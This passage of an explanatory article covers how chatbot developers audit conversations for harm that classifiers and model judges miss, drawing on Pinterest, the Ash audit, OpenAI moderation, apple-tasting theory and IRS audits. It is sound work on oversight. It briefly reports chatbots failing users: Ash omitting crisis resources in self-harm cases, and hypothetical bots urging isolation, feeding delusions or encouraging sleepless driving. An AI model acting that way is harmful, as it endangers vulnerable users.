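Personal attacks made up between 1.5% and 7% of the visible comments, at least 14 times the rate of missed harm in the invented week. In the week's second group, where the rate is 0.04%, a pilot of 50 conversations would find no harm 98% of the time, so it would be no use as a guide. Wei and colleagues found that rarer categories need larger pilots, and that adding more groups eventually stops helping. They also add one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each pilot, so that a group still receives some reviews if its pilot finds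 no positives.

### Pinterest's daily estimates

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has run every day for over a year. It estimates what share of views went to content that breaks a given policy. There are no strata. Each item $j$ has its own chance of selection, proportional to

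$$C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \varepsilon),$$

where $C_j$ is the number of views that day and $s_j$ is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly views and risk affect the draw. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the chance above zero even when the score is close to zero. New items without a score get the day's median score, which keeps them in the frame. Pinterest then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its selection probability, using the Horvitz-Thompson method or a close relative for samples in which the same item can come up twice.

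In the three policy areas that Dobi and colleagues report, using the risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6, 10.8 and 11.4. The precision of the estimates doesn't rise by the same factors, because a few finds with very large weights can dominate the result, as in the invented week. Dobi and colleagues warn of this, and their dashboards therefore show an *effective sample size*, which estimates how many equally weighted items would be as informative. When the risk model changes, the team runs the sampling with both the old and new scores and checks that the estimates agree. A difference larger than chance would explain would mean that the weights did not cancel out the effect of the scores.

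Across policies, Pinterest's estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so they measure something that reports do not. The company keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with an independent count.

A chatbot developer could use the same design with conversations in place of images, but the obstacle is the labour needed to label them. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy, which lets it detect week-to-week changes of about 5 to 6.5%. It can afford this because a language model does the labelling at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Experts label a test set that the model must pass before a new measurement starts, and people then check a random subsample of its daily labels. On such test sets, the model came within about 3% of human reviewers' accuracy. Whether that is close enough depends on how rare the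 harm is.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

When a model judge supplies the labels, its false alarms and misses enter the estimate directly. Let $r$ be the judge's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that it calls harmful. *Specificity* is $1-f$. If the true harm rate is $\lambda$, the judge will call a share

$$q = r\lambda + f(1-\lambda)$$

of conversations harmful. Rogan and Gladen published the solution for $\lambda$ in 1978:

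$$\lambda = \frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

Take the same judge as before, and let it call the top 1% of unflagged conversations harmful. It is right about 630 of them, so its recall is 60%. It is wrong about 9,345 of the 996,450 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 0.938% and a specificity of just over 99%. Without a correction, the developer would report 9,975 missed harms. The correction gives

$$\lambda = \frac{0.01 - 0.00938}{0.6 - 0.00938} \approx 0.00105,$$

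which is the right answer of 1,050 missed harms.

The estimate is right only because the example supplies the exact error rates. If a validation study had put the false-positive rate at 0.9%, the estimate would have been about 1,690, and rounding the rate to 1% would have made it zero. The formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either causes a large relative error in the difference.

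Having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations is more practical than validating the judge more precisely. To measure the judge's false-positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to read about 36,000 harmless conversations, and the corrected estimate of the number of harmful conversations would still be uncertain by about 1,700 in either direction. If they instead read 36,000 randomly drawn unflagged conversations and counted the harmful ones, their estimate would usually be within about 330 of the true number. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a judge with 99% specificity is worth using to decide what people read, but it isn't accurate enough to replace them.

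The uncorrected figure would also be unreliable for tracking trends. If the chatbot improved and the number of missed harms halved, the judge's count would fall by only 3%, from 9,975 to about 9,665, and a slight change in the judge's behaviour could hide that drop. Dobi and colleagues describe the Rogan-Gladen correction as optional and prefer to leave Pinterest's main figure uncorrected while monitoring the labeller's error rates. That can work where violations are common compared with false alarms. They acknowledge that for many policies the labeller's decisions, along with changes in the mix of topics, cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does, and that larger samples don't fix this.

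Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly label one harmless conversation in 1,000 as harmful, the 1,500 reviews in the second group would produce 1.5 false finds on average, adding nearly 1,000 missed harms that don't exist to the estimated total. A second reviewer can check every find because there are so few. Overlooked harms are harder to correct, because nobody knows which of the passed conversations to reread. The developer can mix some known harmful conversations into the audit, leave them out of the count, and see how many the reviewers catch.

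### The audit of Ash

The closest published example from a chatbot is *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), which audited Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. Four of the six authors work for the company, and it helped fund a fifth author's research.

Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-harm. The conversational model is trained to recognise risk and offer crisis resources, such as the US suicide hotline number. Separately, a classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with similar resources. The audit measured how often a conversation with signs of risk got neither.

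The team randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. Each had at least three messages and came from a user who had opted into sharing data for research. A model judge assessed each conversation four times. If it flagged possible risk and the classifier had not, two psychologists reviewed the conversation, and a third settled disagreements. In September, one positive assessment out of four was enough for review. This produced more false alarms than the psychologists could handle, so in December the team required three.

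| | September | December | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge saw possible risk | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Classifier had also detected it | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Clinicians confirmed risk the classifier missed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Ash gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A review queue can't turn up cases like these 80 confirmed ones. The classifier caught at most 85% of the genuine risk among the conversations the judge picked out, and that assumes all 456 of its detections were correct. In 77 of the 80 cases, the conversational model offered crisis resources without the classifier's help. Only the other three would count as missed harms under the invented week's definition, which requires a bad response.

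All three conversations involved self-harm without suicidal intent. One user typed an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. Another promised to contact a person, but Ash gave no hotline number until two sessions later. In the third, Ash calmed the user down without mentioning resources, though it had provided them a week earlier and did so again three days later. Stamatis and colleagues counted all three as failures.

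The reported failure rate is 0.38%, or 3 out of 800, but the 800 include 264 conversations in which clinicians found no risk. Ash failed in 3 of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, or 3.8%. If every classifier detection was correct, Ash failed in 3 of the 536 risk conversations that the judge found, or 0.56%.

None of these figures covers conversations the judge didn't flag. To check those, the team drew 600 of the 20,000 conversations at random and gave them to clinicians who didn't know how the judge or classifier had labeled them. The clinicians found signs of risk in six, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, zero failures in 600 puts the failure rate below 0.5% of all conversations, with 95% confidence.

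This random sample is the strongest part of the audit because it doesn't depend on the judge's view of what counts as risk. But 0.5% is a loose upper limit on the failure rate when only about 1% of conversations involve risk. It would allow about 100 failures in the 20,000 conversations, while the judge-led search found three. Zero failures in the six risk conversations is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% among such conversations.

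The judge also did well on the random sample, flagging all six risk conversations and passing 589 of the other 594, a specificity of 99.2%. With only six cases, its recall is uncertain and could be as low as 54%. Stamatis and colleagues use this lower limit to scale up the three failures they found, and conclude that the true number among the 20,000 was probably between 3 and 5.5. This assumes that Ash handles the cases the judge misses just as well as those it catches. But Ash and the judge are both language models and may well struggle with the same indirect wording, so Ash could do worst on the cases the judge misses.

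The classifier and Ash don't always miss the same signs of risk. In one conversation, a user invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how close they were to acting. When the user later used only the code, the classifier didn't flag it, but Ash recognised it and offered help.

The paper acknowledges that people who share their data for research may differ from other users, and that patterns too rare for a sample of 600 could remain hidden. The researchers can't publish the transcripts, for good reason, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account. A larger random sample would do the most to strengthen the result. To show that Ash fails in fewer than 10% of risk conversations, clinicians would need to find about 30 such conversations, all handled properly. If 1% of conversations involve risk, that means reading 3,000 random conversations, five times the original sample.

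## Dividing review time between flagged cases and exploration

Reviewers who spend time on unflagged conversations have less time for flagged ones. A developer who wants both reviewed has to set an *exploration budget*, the part of review time spent on conversations the flaggers would not have chosen. In the invented week, the team can do 2,500 reviews, exactly enough to read the whole queue, so each exploratory review leaves one flagged conversation unread.

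### What 10% of review time buys

Suppose the team sets aside 10% of its time, or 250 reviews, for unflagged conversations. At a precision of 38%, about 95 of the 250 flagged conversations it skips are harmful, and nobody writes corrected responses for those 95. If the team reviews unflagged conversations at random, it will find about one missed harm every four weeks. It will find about 16 a week if it instead spends the reviews on the 1% of unflagged conversations that the model judge scored highest.

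Moving reviews from the queue to either the judge's top group or a random sample reduces the number of harmful conversations found. A review in the queue is six times as likely to find one as a review in the judge's top group, and about 360 times as likely as a random review. But about 90 of the 95 lost cases would be overt, and the team would still have 810 other overt cases to train on. If the judge is equally good at spotting overt and subtle harm, about 14 of the 16 new cases would be subtle. The team would lose five subtle cases and gain 14, raising its weekly total of subtle cases from 50 to 59. Some of the 14 may also be the first examples of their kind.

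A random review is much harder to justify by what it finds, but the team shouldn't spend all 250 reviews on the judge's top group, because 420 of the 1,050 missed harms are outside it. The judge scored those 420 low, so a search guided by its scores would never reach them. The table compares four ways of splitting the budget, assuming that traffic stays the same all year.

| Random reviews per week | Reviews from the judge's top 1% | Missed harms found per week | Finds per year that the judge had scored low |
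|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 250 | 0 | 0.26 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 150 | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 200 | 12.7 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 250 | 15.8 | 0 |

Random reviews turn up new kinds of harm slowly, even when they make up a large part of the total. If 100 of the 420 low-scored harms each week were of one kind, 100 random reviews a week would have a 41% chance of turning up an example within a year, and 250 a week would have a 73% chance. Random reviews are more useful for measurement. At 250 a week, they add up to 3,250 in a quarter, slightly more than the 3,000 in the previous section's audit.

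Exploration also provides a fair test of the judge. In *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, Cook (2016) simulated a classifier with an AUC of 0.83 on random cases. Its AUC fell to 0.72 when it was tested only on the half of the cases it had scored highest, and rose to 0.94 when a second, highly predictive classifier with unrelated scores chose the test cases. A judge can therefore look worse than it is on cases it picked itself, and better than it is on cases another flagger picked. Half of Cook's simulated cases were positive, so these errors would differ in size for rare harm.

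The team also has to decide which 250 flagged conversations to skip. Dropping those with the lowest classifier scores would lose fewer than 95 harms, but the 50 subtle cases probably score just above the threshold, so the team might lose most of them. Skipping at random within each category is safer, because each flagged case then has a 90% chance of review and the team can weight the reviewed cases accordingly.

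### OpenAI's mix of samples in 2022

Markov and colleagues describe how OpenAI combined random and targeted review to train its moderation classifier. OpenAI drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored every item with the latest version of the classifier. It then chose items for people to label in three ways. It picked some at random, so that part of the training data would still resemble real traffic, and others at random from items that scored above a threshold for some category. It also used *uncertainty sampling*, picking items with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier's predictions were least certain. Choosing items to label by their value for training a model is called *active learning*.

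OpenAI then weighted each group in the combined selection in proportion to the square root of its size, so a group 100 times as large as another counted only 10 times as much. The team changed the mix of methods over time, depending on which categories it most wanted to improve.

To test this approach, Markov and colleagues trained one classifier with active learning and another with random sampling. Both started from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the current classifier scored 500,000 production samples, and the team added about 2,000 of them to the training set. About 40% of the actively chosen samples contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Active learning produced the better classifier in every category.

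The difference mattered most for rare categories. Self-harm made up 0.04% of the sampled user prompts, and hateful content with threats made up 0.017%. At those rates, 2,000 random prompts would contain on average about 0.8 cases of self-harm and 0.3 cases of threatening hate.

Uncertainty sampling can't find harm that the classifier is confidently wrong about. If a conversation encourages a delusion in friendly language and the classifier gives it a score of 0.01, uncertainty sampling will skip it because the score is far from 0.5. The high-score method would also miss it, so only random sampling, of the three methods, can select it.

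OpenAI's quality checks on its labellers had a similar gap. For each category, the company audited ten samples that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the model had given a probability above 50% of being undesired. The second group could reveal harm that a labeller had overlooked, but not harm that both the labeller and the model had missed.

This describes one classifier's training data in 2022, and OpenAI's practice has probably changed. By 2023, OpenAI was using GPT-4 to help label such data. Its more recent studies of ChatGPT traffic used both model judges and random samples, but their purpose was to find chatbot failures, so they don't show how the company now chooses examples for its classifiers.

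### Apple tasting

Theorists study the same trade-off under the name *apple tasting*. A learner receives apples one at a time and must eat or discard each one. It finds out whether an apple was good only by eating it. Similarly, a review team learns a conversation's label only by reading it. The team makes a mistake when it reads a harmless conversation or skips a harmful one.

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, start from a guarantee that Helmbold and colleagues published in 2000. Take a learning method that would make at most $M_+$ false alarms and $M_-$ misses if it saw every label. The team reviews everything this method calls harmful, plus a random share $p$ of everything it calls harmless. Over $T$ conversations, the random reviews waste at most $pT$ readings. The method learns from a miss only when a random review happens to catch it, which takes $1/p$ misses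 on average, so $M_-$ lessons cost $M_-/p$ misses. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

$$M_+ + pT + \frac{M_-}{p}.$$

The best choice is $p = \sqrt{M_-/T}$, which makes the total $M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$. If a classifier could learn to recognize subtle harm from ten examples, a team with a million conversations should randomly review about 0.3% of the apparently harmless ones, or about 3,200. With four times the traffic, it would need only twice as many random reviews.

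The formula counts a wasted review and a missed harm as equally bad. If a missed harm is 100 times worse, the best random share is ten times as large. The guarantee also assumes that some fixed rule that the method can learn separates harmful from harmless conversations perfectly. This assumption fits poorly if the chatbot's behaviour changes with each retraining, since what the method learned from earlier conversations may no longer apply.

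Raman and colleagues' results suggest why rare harm is the difficult case. Suppose that exactly one kind of text is harmful and nobody knows which. A learner who sees every label can make only one mistake. With one-sided feedback, the number of mistakes grows with $\sqrt{T}$, because a learner who assumes that a text is harmless doesn't see its label. If instead every kind of text except one is harmful, a learner with one-sided feedback can also make only one mistake, by reviewing everything and discovering the exception when it comes up.

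These results assume perfect labels. For noisy labels, Raman and colleagues show that the learner makes at most $3\sqrt{LT\log T}$ more mistakes than the best rule in a given set, where $L$ measures the set's complexity. This holds for any sequence of conversations, provided that $L$ is finite.

Unlike the apple taster, a review team can search the log and choose which conversation to read next. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) analyses this version of the problem. For some sets of possible rules, choosing the order keeps the number of mistakes constant or lets it grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of conversations. But if any one of an unlimited number of kinds of conversation could be the only harmful one, mistakes still grow at least roughly with the square root of the number of conversations, so choosing the order can't replace exploration.

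### Fixed shares and uncertainty bonuses

The simplest way to explore is to spend a fixed share of reviews on random conversations and the rest on those the classifier rates most likely to be harmful. Researchers call this *ε-greedy*, where ε is the random share. The random share preserves overlap, however wrong the classifier is. But the team keeps reviewing random conversations at the same rate even when it has little left to learn from them.

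*Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) limits the losses from exploration in each round. Its motivating example is a bank, which finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Some earlier proposals would have the bank learn by accepting everyone at first, which leads to heavy losses. Keswani and colleagues instead explore a little in every round, giving every kind of applicant some chance of a loan while capping the expected share of bad loans.

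In the invented week, 62% of the reviews in the queue go to harmless conversations. If a tenth of all reviews go to exploration and none of them finds any harm, that share rises to

$$0.9 \times 62\% + 10\% = 65.8\%.$$

A developer who can accept 65.8% can therefore keep the exploration budget even in the worst week. Keswani and colleagues also prove that their classifier's predictions converge to those of the best classifier that stays within the cap, assuming that cases keep coming from the same distribution and that the initial classifier is already within the cap.

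An *uncertainty bonus* directs exploration towards kinds of conversation that the team has rarely read. One common version ranks each kind $k$ by

$$\hat p_k + \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_k}},$$

where $\hat p_k$ is the share found harmful so far, $n_k$ is the number of reviews of that kind, and $t$ is the total number of reviews. After 2,500 reviews, a kind with a harm rate of 38% in 1,000 reviews would rank at 0.47. A kind with no harm in ten reviews would rank at 0.88, so the team would read more of it. Unlike sampling near a score of 0.5, this can lead the team to a kind of conversation that the classifier confidently considers safe.

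If harm rates stay constant and labels arrive promptly, methods like this find nearly as much harm as a team that knew from the start which kind of conversation had the highest rate. But they soon shift reviews away from kinds where harm is rare. After about 36 clean reviews, the unfamiliar kind's score would fall below 0.47, and the team would return to the familiar one. If 1% of the unfamiliar kind were harmful, the team would have a 70% chance of seeing 36 clean reviews in a row. The method also gives no bonus to kinds of conversation that aren't on the developer's list.

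*Thompson sampling* explores at random instead. It keeps a range of plausible models, picks one at random in proportion to how well it fits the evidence so far, and acts as if that model were correct. In *Apple Tasting Revisited*, Grant and Leslie (2021) prove a better bound for it than earlier methods had, and approximate versions did better in their experiments. They assume a logistic regression on an item's recorded features gives its chance of being positive. The bound holds on average over the learner's prior beliefs, so it offers little protection if a harm depends on something the features leave out.

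### Limited reviewers and delayed labels

The theory so far assumes that a label arrives as soon as someone asks for it, but review can take days. Singh and colleagues found that the median delay on Bluesky was 7.1 seconds for the "porn" label, which is mostly automated, and 8.4 days for the "rude" label, which relies more on people.

Lykouris and Weng include such delays in a model of content moderation. Posts of several types arrive over time, and the software's only information about a post is its type. The software decides whether to leave each post up, whether to add it to the review queue, and which queued post the reviewers read next. A review reveals how harmful the post is and corrects a wrong decision, but there are too few reviewers to read everything, and a harmful post does damage for as long as it stays up.

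If the typical harm of each type of post is known, the software can send a post for review when the expected damage from relying on its own decision outweighs the delay that another post would add to the queue. When the typical harm isn't known, the obvious solution is to add an uncertainty bonus to the expected damage.

Lykouris and Weng constructed a case in which this fails. In their example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but a video stays relevant for only 1/96 as long as a text post. Text posts arrive first and fill the queue. Even with the bonus, reviewing a text post always looks more valuable than reviewing a video, so reviewers almost certainly never see a video. With no labels for videos, the software leaves all of them up.

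The bonus fails because it includes a review's value for the post in question but not for later decisions, which the label would improve. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a second queue for learning. When it is uncertain whether a type of post is harmful on average, the software puts a post of that type in this queue, and reviewers read it before anything else. The queue holds only one post at a time, and the total number of posts added to it grows only logarithmically with time.

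The benchmark for the new method is an idealised planner that has the same reviewing capacity and knows how harmful each type tends to be. In the long run, the method's extra loss per period grows with the square root of how long posts stay relevant, which is close to the best any method can achieve. The guarantee assumes that reviewers are always right, that how long posts stay relevant is known, and that no type becomes more or less harmful over time.

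Flagged chatbot conversations can take review time away from exploration, just as the text posts can, so a separate queue for learning would be useful. But Lykouris and Weng's rule for filling that queue would stop too early to catch rare harm. It collects labels for a type only until they show whether that type is harmful *on average*. Conversations about relationships might be 99.9% harmless, so the rule would stop after a modest number of reviews and the rare harmful ones would go unread. To find them, the developer would have to give missed harm a very large weight or keep reviewing conversations at random.

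Lykouris and Weng criticise reserving part of human review capacity for labelling, because a fixed reserve can't adapt to busy and quiet periods. This is a drawback for a platform that has to act on posts quickly, but less of one for a developer collecting training data, who can usually wait a few days. A reserve is also easier to protect and explain than an algorithm that recalculates the value of each review.

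### Choosing tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a similar problem. It audits some tax returns because they look suspicious and might bring in revenue. Its National Research Program also audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year. The IRS uses the results from this sample to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, and to train the software that picks suspicious returns.

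In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether one set of audits could both find underpaid tax and estimate the average underpayment. Working with the IRS, they used its random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which the outcome of every return was already known. For each year, a selection method chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received their outcomes a year later. It then estimated the average underpayment across all returns. The selections for the first two years were random, and the team repeated the experiment on 20 subsamples.

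| How the method chose audits | Revenue | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimates | Audits that changed almost nothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Prediction plus uncertainty bonus | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| 10% random, estimate from a model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from the random part alone | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
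| Risk-weighted draw | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Always auditing the most suspicious returns raised the most money, though the differences among the first five methods were within the margin of error. It also gave the worst estimate of underpayment. Making 10% of the audits random cut the average error from 16.4% to 6.1% and cost little or no revenue. An estimate based only on the random audits would be unbiased in theory, but with only 60 a year, the estimates varied widely from one subsample to another.

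Henderson and colleagues' own method, the risk-weighted draw, sorts returns into groups by predicted underpayment, chooses riskier groups more often, and then picks a return at random within the chosen group. Every return has a known chance of selection, so inverse-probability weights give an unbiased estimate. This version raised 3.2 times as much revenue as random audits, but its estimates were 1.7 times as spread out.

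A developer shouldn't expect as good a trade-off. Nearly half of the random tax audits led to a change of at least $200, while only about one in 950 unflagged conversations in the invented week is harmful. Sixty random audits would find about 28 incorrect returns, but 60 random conversations would usually contain no harm. Henderson and colleagues also suspect that picking only suspicious returns did well in their test partly because prediction errors and yearly changes in the returns led the method to try varied cases anyway. They warn that this might not be enough in a larger population.

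The uncertainty bonus led to more audits of people with high incomes, for whom predictions were least reliable, without raising more money. Some uncertainty doesn't go away with more data, so in a chat service, a bonus for conversations whose labels are hard to predict could keep sending reviewers to ones on which even clinicians disagree. The team should track how often two reviewers disagree about a kind of conversation before it spends more exploration time there.

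### Setting the share

No formula gives the right percentage for every service, but a developer can begin by reserving a minimum share of review time for randomly chosen conversations, which nobody may use for the flagged queue even in a busy week. Otherwise, random review is the easiest thing to cut, because skipping it almost never has a visible consequence. When Henderson and colleagues wrote, the IRS's random audits had been declining for several years, and there was pressure to reduce them further.

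The minimum exploration budget should depend on what the developer wants to claim. By the rule of three, ruling out a missed-harm rate above 0.1% takes 3,000 random reviews that find no harm. Finishing these within a quarter takes about 230 reviews a week, or 9% of the invented team's time. At 100 a week it would take 30 weeks. If the developer also wants new training examples, it would need to set aside time to review conversations from the judge's top group. Adding 145 of these reviews to the 230 random ones would bring the exploration budget to 15%. Each week, the team would find about nine missed harms, but about 143 harmful conversations in the queue would go unreviewed.

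The share of review time spent on random exploration should rise after a new model, a new classifier or a major product change, because older labels describe the system before the change. Random review is especially useful in the first week because it can catch a widespread problem that no flagger was built to detect. If an update causes a new harm in 1% of conversations, 250 random reviews have a 92% chance of including at least one case. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is only 22%, and doubling the reviews to 500 raises it to 39%. The team can return to the usual share once reviewers have labeled conversations from the new version for a few weeks and found no unfamiliar problems.

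Severity should also affect where the team explores. Suppose 5% of unflagged conversations concern medicines or a personal crisis, where a bad answer could do serious damage. The team could give half of its random reviews to this group. Each conversation in the group would then be 19 times as likely to be reviewed as one outside it. The other half should go to the rest of the traffic, because nobody knows in advance which topics can lead to severe harm. The team would then need to weight its estimates, as in any stratified audit.

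Finally, the team should look at what reviewers have found in each part of the budget. If reviewers keep finding new kinds of harm in the judge's top group, the team should give that search more time. If they find only harms that the flaggers already catch well, the time would be better spent elsewhere. Finding no harm in the random part is no reason to cut it, because clean reviews lower the upper limit on missed harm.

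### When severe cases are waiting

Reading random conversations about recipes and spreadsheets can seem irresponsible while flagged conversations about suicide are waiting, because the random ones are almost certainly harmless and a reviewer may be able to help someone in a flagged one.

This objection is right for urgent cases, so the developer should exclude them from the trade-off. If 200 of the 2,500 flagged conversations in the hypothetical week suggest that someone is in immediate danger, reviewers should read all 200 first. They can then skip some of the other 2,300 to make room for the 250 exploratory reviews.

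Putting every severe flagged harm first is harder to justify when the purpose of review is training. The only severe harms in the queue are those the flaggers recognise. A chatbot that encourages a sleepless user to drive around the clock could get someone killed, but the flaggers miss this kind of harm 95% of the time. If reviewers skip some flagged cases, hundreds of similar ones remain to train on, whereas a kind of harm that nobody has discovered gets no corrections and can recur every week.

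If a team still has too few reviewers to keep up with the urgent cases, it should suspend exploration but set a date for resuming it. Without a date, exploration would never resume if the queue stayed full. If the urgent cases still take up all the review time by then, the developer needs more reviewers.

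## Turning audit findings into training examples

With a 15% exploration budget, the team in the invented example finds about nine missed harms a week, compared with about 800 harmful conversations in the flagged queue. After 13 weeks, it has found roughly 120 missed harms and corrected 10,500 responses from the queue. If every pair counts equally in fine-tuning, about 1% of the safety corrections come from missed harms, although missed harms are more than half of all harm.

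The developer can increase each finding's effect on training by searching the log for similar conversations, writing variants and giving the finding more weight. The developer also has to remove similar conversations from the examples of good behaviour. None of these steps should use the findings set aside for testing.

### Searching for similar conversations

Suppose a random review turns up a conversation in which the chatbot encourages a user to cut off their friends, and 100 unflagged conversations a week resemble it. Software can turn each conversation into a list of numbers, as Clio does with its summaries, and reviewers can then read the unflagged conversations whose numbers are closest to those of the one they found. If the closest 300 include 60 of the 100, one in five is harmful. Reviewers choosing at random would have to read about 10,000 conversations to find each one. But 300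 reviews take 12% of the team's week, so reviewers should start with the closest matches and stop when they no longer find harmful ones.

If the software compared full texts, it would mostly find other conversations about friendship. Comparing short descriptions of what the chatbot did, such as "advised the user to end several friendships", could also turn up a conversation about a marriage or a church.

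The developer should store these labels separately from the audit labels. Reviewers read these conversations because they resembled a known harm, so counting those conversations in the audit would inflate the estimate of missed harm.

### Writing variants of a find

A person or a model can also rewrite an audit finding with a different user, language or lead-up. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) describes a generator that receives a failed example with feedback on what went wrong, then writes a contrasting example to clarify where the rule applies. The system is meant for improving prompts, not for safety training, but a chatbot developer could use the same instructions.

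Generated examples tend to be too easy when they don't start from a real failure. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), which studies general instruction-following, explains that unguided generation produces too many examples of skills the model already has. Making the output more random increased its surface variety but didn't reliably make it more useful for training.

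The developer can therefore run each variant through the current chatbot and keep the ones it answers badly. *DataRx* (2026) uses a similar test to choose safety examples. It gives high scores to examples where the model's own answer is harmful and a reference answer is much safer, and low scores to examples the model already refuses, because they teach it little.

Someone should also read a sample of the variants, because a model that misses why the original was harmful may turn a subtle harm into an overt one. Even 100 variants of one conversation are based on one user's situation, so they can't show how else the harm occurs in real traffic.

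### How much weight to give a find

The weights that correct an audit's estimate of prevalence can make training worse. The earlier audit sampled 3,000 unflagged conversations, half from the judge's top group and half from the rest. If reviewers find 95 harmful conversations in the top group one week and one in the rest, each of the 95 gets a weight of 6.65 and the one from the rest gets 658. The 950 harmful conversations in the queue each get a weight of 1, because reviewers read the whole queue.

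The table shows how much each group contributes to the fine-tuning loss, assuming all pairs have about the same loss before weighting. The last row also assumes that 50 of the queue cases, 20 of the top-group finds and the single find are severe.

| Weighting | 950 queue cases | 95 top-group finds | 1 find from the rest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every pair counts once | 90.8% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Audit weights | 42.4% | 28.2% | 29.4% |
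| Audit weights capped at 10 | 59.7% | 39.7% | 0.6% |
| Severe cases count 10 times, others once | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.6% |

With audit weights, one conversation accounts for 29% of the loss. Fine-tuning usually processes pairs in small batches, and in a batch of 32 this pair would contribute about 93% of the batch's loss. The model could memorize the wording of that one reply, and any flaw in it would count 658 times. In weeks when the audit finds nothing in the rest, that group has no influence on training. These swings average out over repeated estimates, but the developer trains each model on one particular set of finds.

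The weight is also unsuitable for training because it estimates how many harmful conversations the one found in the audit represents, whatever kind of harm they contain. That works for counting, but most of the others may have nothing to do with cutting off friends, and training on 658 copies of this correction won't teach the model to avoid those other harms.

Capping the weight at 10 removes the danger, but it also gives harms outside the judge's top group less influence than their frequency justifies. Searching for similar conversations can restore some of that influence. The 60 similar conversations, each with a weight of 1, together have six times the influence of one finding capped at 10, and they give the model 60 different texts to learn from.

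Severity weights depend on how much damage a harm does instead of how many cases a find represents. OpenAI's safe-completion training for GPT-5 applies this idea through rewards. Yuan and colleagues give each response a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and reward the model with

$$r = h \times s.$$

A response with a severe violation has a safety score of 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is, while one with a borderline violation loses only part of the reward. Yuan and colleagues compared this training with refusal training on two otherwise matched models. Human raters judged a third fewer responses clearly unsafe from the model trained this way, but the two methods also differed in ways other than how severity affects the reward.

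A developer can combine the approaches by multiplying the audit weight by a severity weight, as long as the cap applies to the product.

### Cleaning the pool of safe examples

If the developer uses unflagged conversations as examples of safe behavior, some of them may contain the harm that the audit has just found. In a random sample of 50,000 unflagged conversations, the chatbot encourages users to cut off their friends in about five, so a single corrected example would be outnumbered about five to one. The developer should search the conversations chosen as safe examples as well as the log, including any older examples that will be used to train the next model.

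Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, measured the effect of a similar mistake on simulated patients, only a quarter of whom were tested. A model that counted untested patients as healthy had a median AUC of 0.657, compared with 0.815 for a model trained only on the tested patients. A quarter of all the patients had the condition, so the mistake may do less damage on average in a chat log where harm is rare.

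Of the closest 300 conversations, 240 show the chatbot discussing friendship without doing harm, and the developer will need examples like that. Deleting all 300 without reading them would be quicker, but it would remove those examples.

### Repairs that need no random labels

Some statistical methods use data the developer already has to try to make up for missing labels. They could help train a classifier or clean the pool of safe examples, but someone would still have to write the corrected responses.

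The method from the Allegheny County hotline uses experts' decisions as labels where those decisions are highly predictable. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) refines this method by adding a check that the prediction doesn't rest on just one or a few experts.

The team tested this on emergency-room records with 20 simulated experts. The task was to identify patients who needed priority, but the recorded outcome showed only who was hospitalised. When the experts were right in the cases they agreed on, their decisions raised the AUC from 0.796 to 0.858. When all of them turned away every woman, the AUC fell from 0.795 to 0.602. A weaker shared bias, in which they turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, caused no such drop because their decisions weren't consistent enough for the method to copy. These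 tests show when expert agreement is a good label, but they don't measure how well it replaces a missing outcome, because every patient had a recorded one.

De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes experts are right when they agree, and that data on decisions can't confirm this. That assumption is risky for chat review, where a gap in the review form could lead every reviewer to let the same harm through, just as all the simulated experts turned away women.

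Chang and Wiens train a model on the labelled cases, then use it to give each unlabelled case a pseudo-label, which is the estimated probability that the case is positive. They retrain the model on both the real labels and the pseudo-labels, and repeat the estimating and retraining until the results settle. The retraining also accounts for each case's estimated chance of being tested, because some groups are tested more readily than others.

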